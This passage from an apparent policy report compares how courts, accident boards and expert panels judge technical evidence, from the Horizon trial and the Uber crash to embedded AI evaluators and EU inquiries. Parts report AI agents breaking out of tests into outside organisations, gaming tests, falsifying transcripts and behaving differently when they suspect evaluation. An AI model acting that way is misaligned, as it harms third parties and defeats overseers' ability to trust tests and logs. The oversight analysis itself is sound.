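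At trial, Fraser had to answer a numbered list of questions called the Horizon Issues. They included whether bugs could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts, how robust the system was, and whether Fujitsu staff could change branch records remotely. He did not have to decide whether any particular subpostmaster had stolen money.

The most important evidence was the Known Error Log, which Fujitsu's support engineers had used for years to describe faults, their symptoms and how to deal with them. The Post Office's lawyers at first called the log a red herring, but Fujitsu eventually had to hand over thousands of entries and the engineers' records of individual incidents.

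Someone who cannot program could follow many of these records. At a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, the subpostmaster tried to record the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not close as it should have, and each further press of the key recorded the money again. Horizon counted £32,000, so the branch seemed to be missing £24,000 that had never existed. Fujitsu later searched for similar duplicates and found 112. The engineers had also written their notes to get the system working, before they had any reason to help either side in a lawsuit.

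English courts can order rival experts to meet without the lawyers and write down what they agree and disagree on, with reasons. Coyne and Worden wrote four such statements. *Second joint statement of Jason Coyne and Dr Robert Worden* (2019) contains a table of bugs with evidence of a financial effect on branches and marks where the two experts differed. They put the number of bugs with strong evidence of a lasting effect on branch accounts at between 12 and 29.

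Fraser no longer had to decide whether Horizon had produced false shortfalls, because the Post Office's own expert accepted that it had. The two sides still disagreed about how many bugs there were and how often they did damage.

Worden argued partly from statistics, estimating that a bug was very unlikely to have affected any given branch in any given month. Fraser rejected the approach. Arguments of this type can mislead because bugs that affect few accounts can still cause a large share of shortfalls. Suppose 3 million monthly branch accounts contain 1,000 false shortfalls caused by bugs and 2,000 real ones caused by theft. The chance that a bug causes a shortfall in any one monthly account is 1 in 3,000. But a shortfall that has already appeared has a 1 in 3 chance of being false, and only people with shortfalls end up in court.

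The joint statements did not bind the judge. In *Third Joint Statement of Jason Coyne and Dr Robert Worden* (2019), the experts agreed that Horizon was "relatively robust," but added that robust did not mean infallible. Fraser decided in December 2019 that the version in use until 2010 had not been remotely robust. He had the log and the incident records, so he could examine what the system had done instead of relying on the experts' agreed description.

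Partway through the trial, the Post Office asked Fraser to step down for bias. He refused, but the request caused significant delay. The statement of March 1 leaves out several issues because new witness statements from the Post Office's side arrived too late for the experts to consider. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, concluded that a party needs a realistic case backed by careful evidence. They are the subpostmasters' barristers, but the judgment supports their conclusion. Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat.

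Later events supported the judgment. The Court of Appeal relied on it in 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in England and Wales by statute.

### The presumption that computers work

Horizon evidence was hard to challenge partly because Parliament had repealed a rule about computer evidence in 1999. The rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its output. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had considered this a burden with little benefit.

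Courts then fell back on an older presumption, which the commission had described in 1997. They assume that a machine was in order unless there is evidence to the contrary. But that evidence is usually inside the system, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, and the defendant has no access to it. Misra needed the error log to cast doubt on Horizon, but she had little chance of getting it without first casting that doubt.

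*Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), published by the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, introduces a paper by lawyers and computer scientists that proposed a two-stage procedure. Anyone relying on computer evidence would first disclose routine records, such as records of known errors and how the operator dealt with them. They would have to prove the system reliable only if those records raised doubts.

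The UK government opened a review with *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence. In the accompanying press release, it attributed the Post Office convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. If that were the whole explanation, better disclosure might be enough and the presumption that computers work correctly could stay, but the presumption also made those failures easier, because prosecutors who need not prove that a computer works have less reason to look for its faults.

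According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords on March 10, 2026, to abolish the presumption and let courts admit challenged computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and that criminal justice had not ground to a halt in either country. Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system. The minister preferred to change court rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

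The *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, mention "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer was working. The concern is fair, since most prosecutions now include phone records, messages or bank data. The committee approved a narrower draft on computer records and hearsay for ministers to discuss with the peers. The next set of rules, most of which took effect on October 5, did not change the part on hearsay, and the presumption remains in force.

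### What made the better outcomes possible

| Procedure | Who judged the technical question | What the experts could examine | How the answer has held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspartame, 1980–81 | Three scientists, then the commissioner | Searle's studies, after audits | The commissioner's approval has mostly held up |
| Breast implants, 1996–98 | Four neutral scientists | The research, with both sides' material | Mostly, on the question asked |
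| Toyota, NASA review, 2010–11 | NASA engineers | Most of the relevant software | Incomplete, as NASA itself warned |
| Toyota, *Bookout*, 2013 | A jury | The source code, in secret | Unresolved |
| Horizon, Misra's trial, 2010 | A jury | Few of the fault records | Wrong |
| Horizon Issues, 2019 | A judge | The error log and incident records | Confirmed |

Disclosure made the clearest difference. Misra's jury and Fraser considered the same computer system and heard rival experts, but only Fraser had the error log. Misra was also a single defendant, while the subpostmasters in 2019 had pooled their claims and found an investor to pay for lawyers, who could then force the Post Office to hand over documents. Most of their £58 million settlement went on the costs of the case. A single victim of an AI failure could rarely afford such a case, which is an argument for giving regulators the power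 to demand the records, as accident investigators can in some industries.

Neutral experts helped in the implant litigation, where the evidence was mostly published research that any qualified person could read. In the Toyota case, neutrality could not make up for missing information. NASA had no stake in the answer but did not analyze one of the chips, while Barr, whom the plaintiffs paid, had more time with the code. Neither expert in the Horizon trial was neutral in this sense, but the judge still reached the right answer because the experts' joint statements showed how much they agreed on and he could check the rest against the log.

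Time helped mainly because the experts used it to read more evidence. Pointer's panel took two years to review a whole field, so its report came after the largest settlement. Officials who cannot wait that long can ask experts for less, as Judge Jones did.

Narrow questions also helped novices. Fraser's numbered list and Pointer's question about general causation allowed answers that later evidence might confirm or refute. The *Bookout* jury had to decide in one verdict whether the software was defective and whether it had caused a particular crash, so nobody can tell how strong the jury found the evidence on each point.

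An official dealing with an AI failure could therefore ask the developer early on for the alerts, bug reports and staff notes from before the failure became public, which are the nearest equivalent of the Known Error Log. OpenAI's records of its June 27 and July 5 alarms are an example. Each side's experts could then read the records and write a joint statement before any hearing, with every claim numbered and marked as agreed or disputed.

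## Independent investigation of accidents and AI incidents

By the time a judge read the Horizon error log in 2019, many subpostmasters had already served their sentences. Transport accident investigators can take records on the day of a crash without waiting for a lawsuit, even if the company objects. People who want a similar body for AI often start from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

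### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and selected accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The board cannot write regulations, fine companies or prosecute anyone. It is independent of the Department of Transportation, whose rules may have contributed to an accident.

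A major investigation goes roughly like this:

1. A team leaves for the site, often within hours. Investigators may enter the property, take the wreckage and recorders, copy records and issue subpoenas. Other federal agencies must give way to them unless the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, decides that someone may have caused the accident on purpose.
2. The lead investigator names "parties," such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, which supply specialists. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The parties work in groups under NTSB staff and may not release information without permission.
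3. Each group writes up the facts, and the board publishes them. Parties may propose conclusions, but only NTSB staff write the analysis.
4. The members vote in public on a probable cause and a list of contributing factors. They also make recommendations, which nobody has to follow.

When the board uses parties, it asks a manufacturer to help investigate its own product. It accepts this because the manufacturer knows the machine best and the other parties have reasons to object if the manufacturer slants the facts. After an AI failure, one company may hold the model, the test environment and the logs. In the Hugging Face case, the natural party to challenge the other company's account would have been Hugging Face, which kept its own records of the attack.

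The board enforces its rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company published its own account of the cause, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information about a door panel blowout on an airliner because Boeing had discussed the investigation with reporters. Under such rules, OpenAI could not have published its own explanation of the Hugging Face break-in in August. The public would have heard less that month, but the company's account would not have come out before others.

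Federal law also bars lawyers from using any part of the board's report in a suit for damages. They may use the investigators' factual reports, and investigators may testify about facts but not give opinions. Engineers can therefore speak more freely, and board members need not worry that their wording will decide a lawsuit, but injured people have to prove the cause again in court. The arrangement would be much harder to defend if the factual reports were also secret.

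### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own software. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
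|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | It recognized a collision risk but held back any braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |

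Uber's software did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Every time it changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road.

The car was traveling at about 43 miles per hour, or 63 feet a second. It was about 350 feet away when its radar detected her, and hard braking on a dry road would have stopped it in roughly 90 feet. With 1.2 seconds left, it was 76 feet away, and immediate hard braking would still have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to about 16.

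Other safeguards had failed or were missing. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The operator had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show. Uber had recently gone from two people in each car to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown operators using their phones.

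In November 2019 the board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works as contributing factors. It traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture." It also noted that Herzberg had taken drugs and crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona had supervised the testing too little.

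These causes are compatible, and the board did not try to give each a percentage, but their order matters. Someone who read only the probable cause would think the problem was a distracted employee. The software's design appears among the causes only by implication, under Uber's assessment of risks. Nguyen and colleagues worry about the reverse in AI incidents, that a finding which begins with the model will let managers escape blame.

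Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks of the crash. In 2019, a prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

The board's recommendations addressed the contributing factors more than the probable cause. It asked federal regulators to require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and asked Arizona to require a plan for keeping operators attentive. A legislator with no engineering training could see from the published facts why each recommendation would have helped.

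### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board, the closest American attempt to copy the NTSB for computers, lasted less than three years. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022, following an executive order by President Biden. Its members, about 15 in all, served part-time and came from government agencies and companies such as Google. The board could not issue subpoenas.

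It published three reports. In 2022 it examined Log4j, free software used inside many other programs, and warned that a flaw in it would remain a danger for a decade or more. In 2023 it described how Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers, got into well-defended companies with simple tricks such as taking over employees' phone numbers.

The third report, in April 2024, tested whether a voluntary board could criticize a powerful company. Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. The board found that Microsoft's avoidable errors had allowed the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul.

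The board also corrected Microsoft's account of the cause. Microsoft had suggested in September 2023 that the hackers probably found the key in a file saved after a system crash. It later concluded that it had no evidence of this, but did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The published explanation was technically plausible, so no outsider could have discovered the error from it.

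Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, so the case shows only that the Cyber Safety Review Board could be tough on one cooperating company. The next company might not have been as open. In January 2025, as President Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board had just begun investigating how Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies, and it never finished. The department could end the board's work with a letter because, unlike the NTSB, the board was not established by statute.

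### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have started to invite investigators in. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR, the nonprofit that co-wrote the outside report on the Hugging Face incident, had started work. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to Boero (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic says some information could help malicious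 actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators will study it and publish reasoned conclusions (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

METR's first large publication after that announcement showed how redaction can limit what an independent investigator is able to show readers. METR used internal records and interviews to examine whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered but could not show the redacted material.

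A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. On December 4, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, but admitted, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). The committee therefore has to decide whether to trust METR without being able to check all the evidence, as Goldman's novice does initially.

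OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Its terms differ from one to the next:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring tools | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
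| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and reward hacking | Six weeks, unpaid; OpenAI approves the staff and decides each request for more access |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out disclosure periods that let the company ask for publication to be delayed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its redaction terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects what readers can conclude.

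NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An internal research model led the Hugging Face attack, so under these terms Transluce could have studied that model but not published its findings. The unredacted findings would have gone to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

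Another of Apollo's terms would limit an inquiry into management. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored the June 27 alarm. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions, whereas an NTSB investigator could subpoena the manager.

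### Access against independence

Critics mainly object that evaluators who depend on a company's permission are not independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. By the standards that apply to accountants, METR might have to recuse itself.

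METR is more financially independent. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It also has a paid contract to help the European Union's AI Office, which is looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR, a small nonprofit, therefore works inside both companies and advises their regulator, partly because so few people can do this work.

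METR's published record is some evidence that it can disagree with its hosts. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and Anthropic planned changes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings were unwelcome, but neither would have forced Anthropic to withdraw a product, and METR has not yet had to publish one that would.

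Some other arrangements appear less independent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such work and no standard for what evaluators should see.

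Another concern is that tough reports will deter companies from cooperating. The METR and Redwood Research investigators admitted that this concern affected some of what they wrote about OpenAI. If evaluators can investigate only by invitation, each harsh report gives other companies a reason not to invite them, and evaluators may soften their findings to avoid that. The public would not know that a company had withheld an invitation or that an evaluator had softened a report.

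So far the visible evidence suggests that evaluators don't lose access by publishing harsh reports. METR published a detailed and unflattering account of OpenAI's agents in August, and OpenAI invited METR back in November. But OpenAI was facing lawsuits and congressional inquiries by then, and refusing would have looked bad. If harsh reports do have consequences for evaluators, these may show up in the terms of access, since a company can welcome evaluators and still choose which models they may write about.

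Aviation handles the problem by separating serious accidents from near misses. Cooperation is compulsory after a crash, so no one can refuse for fear of a harsh report. For near misses, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names, and regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations. The unauthorized notes that OpenAI's staff noticed in May would fit the confidential channel, and the July break-in would call for compulsory cooperation.

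Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, raises a more basic objection. Speaking for herself in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accident investigator can compare a broken part with an engineering standard. Without such standards, an AI evaluator's verdict is mostly personal judgment, and keeping the evidence secret prevents other researchers from developing them. This is a strong reason to limit redactions but a weaker reason to delay embedding evaluators, since they can collect the evidence needed to develop standards.

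### When a model suspects a test

Unlike an aircraft part, an AI model may behave differently in a laboratory when it is being watched. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior.

Suppose a model attacks outside systems in 10 percent of runs when it believes the situation is real and in 0.1 percent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of a laboratory's runs, the laboratory will see attacks in about 1.1 percent of them. The company then retrains the model, and the rate falls to 0.2 percent. The retraining may have made the model safer, but the rate would fall by the same amount if the model behaved exactly as before in real situations and now suspected a test in 99 percent of the laboratory's runs.

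Suspicion that it is being tested can also make a model look or behave worse. A model that mistakes a real company's server for part of an exercise may attack the server more freely.

A model may behave differently when it detects a test, which weakens the evidence from rerunning a failure with and without a safeguard. Such reruns are still useful, but experts who report them should say how often the model mentioned being tested. They should also reproduce the original instructions and software as closely as they can, because any new detail may reveal that the rerun is a test.

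Records of what a model did before anyone planned to examine it become more valuable for the same reason. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limits of testing only a finished model shortly before release. It argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators inside a company can read logs from training and everyday internal work, though METR found that OpenAI's agents had made small falsifications in some of their transcripts.

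### Proposals in Congress

No US government body can compel an AI company to preserve and hand over such records after every serious incident. In November 2026, lawmakers from both parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Related proposals would add safeguards for the government's own AI agents. Opponents have blocked a separate bill for an AI Safety Board.

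The history of the Cyber Safety Review Board suggests that Congress should create an AI board by statute, so that it is harder to abolish, and give it full-time investigators and subpoena power, so that it does not depend on voluntary cooperation for evidence. The board would also need authority to make a company preserve the model itself, including saved copies from earlier in training, because those are the closest equivalent to the wreckage in a crash investigation. If Congress copies the ban on using findings in damages suits, it should also copy the practice of publishing the facts.

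Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits of the largest companies' models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, the company's first endorsement of a federal requirement for outside assessment. An audit can find weak safeguards before an accident, but an auditor usually checks a company against existing rules, whereas an accident investigator can conclude that the rules were wrong.

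### The European Union's inquiries

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to require developers of the most powerful models to provide information. It can also open investigations that can lead to fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's annual sales.

The AI Office used those powers after two sets of break-ins. One was the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed the other, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Its requests to leading developers cover outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot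 break out of.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg story that formal investigations may follow in December or January. The Commission says only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers. It wants to know whether the agents broke into any organization based in the EU. Hugging Face is an American company with French founders and an office in Paris.

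Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and on a plain reading this covers both incidents because they happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception is aimed at planned trials, and neither company planned to test its agents on third parties' computers.

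People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including those that arise from development, and both companies already sell such models. The companies could respond that this duty applies to models on the market, not to internal experiments.

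OpenAI's case is less clear-cut than that answer suggests, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, later went on sale. The Commission could argue that OpenAI's tests of Sol were part of the risk assessment for a future product. Judges would decide whether that argument works, but it depends on what OpenAI was testing Sol for in July, which the AI Office can find in the company's records.

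Unlike the NTSB, the AI Office can punish the companies it questions, so their lawyers will review every answer before the companies send it. It can also fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers, which the Cyber Safety Review Board could not do when Microsoft left an incorrect explanation public for months. However, if the lawyers are right about the exemption, the office could question OpenAI and Anthropic about the models they sell but not about the tests in which the break-ins happened.

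## Scientific advisory bodies and consensus reports

The European AI Office can question a company about one incident, but officials who write rules for a whole industry also need to know about broader patterns, such as how often AI agents leave their test environments and which safeguards stop them. The evidence is scattered across many studies of uneven quality, so governments appoint advisory bodies, which are panels of experts who review the research and explain the findings to officials.

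### What a panel can do that a hearing cannot

An advisory body has months to look for studies that neither side would mention, grade them, combine them and say how confident it is in the result. At a hearing, witnesses mostly present evidence for their own views, and legislators have to combine the testimony in their heads.

In health policy, reviewers often use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of a body of research as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high, and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as small samples or conflicting results. Legislators don't get a rating like this when two witnesses cite conflicting studies.

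Combining studies can reveal an effect that no single study shows clearly. Suppose three laboratories each run 100 agents without a safeguard and 100 with it, and each sees six break-ins without it and two with it. If the safeguard did nothing, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favor about 14 percent of the time, so a skeptic could dismiss each result. Together the laboratories saw 18 break-ins without the safeguard and six with it, and chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 1 percent of the time. Combining the results this way is valid only if the tests were comparable and did not share a flaw.

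Panels can also define their terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the United Nations, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" for at least 90 percent. Without such definitions, a senator who hears a witness call a danger "likely" has to guess what probability the witness means.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, treats producing evidence, synthesizing it and forming a consensus as separate tasks. He also discusses certifying which evidence is credible, a task that comes between the first two. All of these tasks are necessary, but AI researchers do some of them better than others.

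AI researchers produce plenty of evidence. NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. The field is weaker at certifying that evidence because it has no equivalent of GRADE, the system used in medicine to rate the quality of evidence, and because much of the evidence that matters to officials appears in company reports that no journal has reviewed. Bommasani thought the field had one good synthesis, the International AI Safety Report, but no working process for forming consensus.

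By these standards, the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in has barely got past the first task. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR have produced evidence, but no neutral body has certified OpenAI's logs or combined the three accounts into one.

### How often the FDA follows its committees

The FDA has consulted advisory committees enough times for researchers to measure how often officials follow their advice. The committees consist mainly of outside medical and scientific experts, who usually vote on whether the agency should approve or restrict a drug. The agency does not have to follow the vote.

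Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared committee votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the agency had done by November 2022. The agency had acted in line with 262 of 298 votes, or 88 percent. They cite earlier studies that found agreement rates of 78 percent for 2008 to 2015 and, for new drugs only, 72 percent for 1997 to 2006.

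For new drugs, the results were:

| | FDA approved the drug | FDA had not approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Committee voted yes | 142 | 5 |
| Committee voted no | 20 | 40 |

Some of this agreement would occur even if the committees had no influence. They voted yes on 71 percent of these drugs, and the FDA eventually approved 78 percent. Two bodies that decided at random at those rates would agree about 62 percent of the time (0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22). The actual rate of 88 percent is well above that, but by less than the 88 percent figure alone suggests.

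When the FDA disagrees with its advisory committees, it is usually by approving a drug they voted against. It approved a third of those drugs, and failed to approve only 3 percent of the drugs that committees supported. But half of the approvals after a no vote came more than 700 days later, by which time the manufacturer may have had new results, so many were not simple overrulings. One year after the vote, the agency had approved only 8 of the 66 drugs that committees had voted against.

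The FDA overruled its advisers on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, approving it after they voted nearly unanimously against it. It also approved two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, without waiting for the trial results its advisers had wanted to see first.

The FDA now consults its drug advisory committees less often. They met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. Daval and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the cost of meetings and greater reliance on the agency's own reviewers. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, interprets the same figures less charitably, suggesting that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal.

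### Why agreement does not show that the advice was right

A high rate of agreement could mean that the committees persuade the FDA, that advisers are good at predicting what the agency already intends to do, or that the agency arranges its committees to get the answer it wants. Daval and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

Even if the committees persuade the agency, both may be wrong. They largely judge the same trials, which the manufacturer has usually paid for, so a flaw in a trial can mislead them both. An agency can also be right to reject advice. In the aspartame case, the commissioner rejected his board's advice on tumors, and later evidence mostly supported him.

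To find out whether the advice was good, researchers would have to follow each drug for years and see whether it helped patients. They could do this for the 20 drugs that the FDA approved after a no vote, but they would learn much less about the five that it never approved despite a yes vote, because few patients ever take such a drug. A count of harmful approvals would therefore miss any helpful drugs that the FDA never approved.

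If an AI regulator followed a panel's advice to block a model and no disaster occurred, nobody could easily tell whether the model had been dangerous.

### The International AI Safety Report

The best-known advisory report on AI grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, to lead a review of research on advanced AI. The first full edition came out in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, followed in February 2026.

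A team of more than 30 people writes the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel whose members come from more than 30 countries and international organizations. OpenAI, Anthropic, and Hugging Face were among the companies that reviewed the 2026 edition. The writers decide which comments to accept, and they make no policy recommendations.

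The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the rules for the first report. Under these rules, the chair tries to bring the advisory panel to a consensus and, if that fails, decides what the text will say. Panel members, whom governments and the UN nominated, can have any remaining objections noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules give researchers on the writing team no such right, although the report must say where and why experts in general disagree.

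The 2026 edition does report such disagreements. For example, some economists expect new jobs to make up for those AI eliminates, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. Bengio and colleagues also separate risks with strong real-world evidence, such as harm from AI-generated media, from risks whose evidence comes mostly from laboratory studies and theory.

Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who contributed to the first edition and is skeptical of arguments about AI ending humanity, considers this useful. He says areas of disagreement are often the ones that need more research (Ali, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*).

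The report's weakness is its age, since the 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, more than seven months before the Hugging Face break-in. It did warn that models were increasingly exploiting loopholes in tests, which OpenAI's agents tried to do in July. That warning would have given officials some reason to believe METR's account of the agents' motives, but the report could not have covered what happened at OpenAI.

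### The UN and EU panels

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats. The Secretary-General proposed a list, and the Assembly appointed everyone on it in February 2026. Members serve in a personal capacity, and their findings do not need UN approval. They may not recommend policies or examine military uses of AI. Their three-year term runs until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

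The panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), appeared on July 1, about two weeks before Hugging Face announced the break-in. It says that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that agents have already violated instructions in some cases. It also lists subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including how well existing AI rules work. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), and the panel can publish shorter briefs before then.

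The European Union's AI Act gives a scientific panel a role in enforcement. The European Commission selects the experts, who must be independent of AI developers and publish their interests. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that sets out the facts and their reasons. The Commission can then demand documents or evaluate the model, but it does not have to.

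| Body | Who chooses the experts | What they produce | Can they get company records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair chooses the writers; governments and international organizations nominate the advisory panel | A report, so far about once a year | Only if companies agree |
| UN panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | An annual report and occasional briefs | Only if companies agree |
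| EU panel | The European Commission | Advice and alerts to the AI Office | They can ask the Commission to request them |

None of these bodies appears to have ruled on the cause of a particular AI failure. The international report and the UN panel review research on AI in general. The briefs the UN panel has mentioned so far cover broad subjects such as child safety and the environment. The EU panel could raise an alert about a model involved in a failure, but an alert only gives reasons for suspicion, and the AI Office would investigate. The AI Act's exemption for research could also hinder an alert about a model that OpenAI used only internally.

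The panels could still help with such a case if officials separated the general question from the particular one, as Judge Pointer did with breast implants. An AI panel could say whether reinforcement learning is known to make models cheat on tests. Investigators with access to OpenAI's records would then have to establish how much reinforcement learning contributed in July.

### Members, money and minority views

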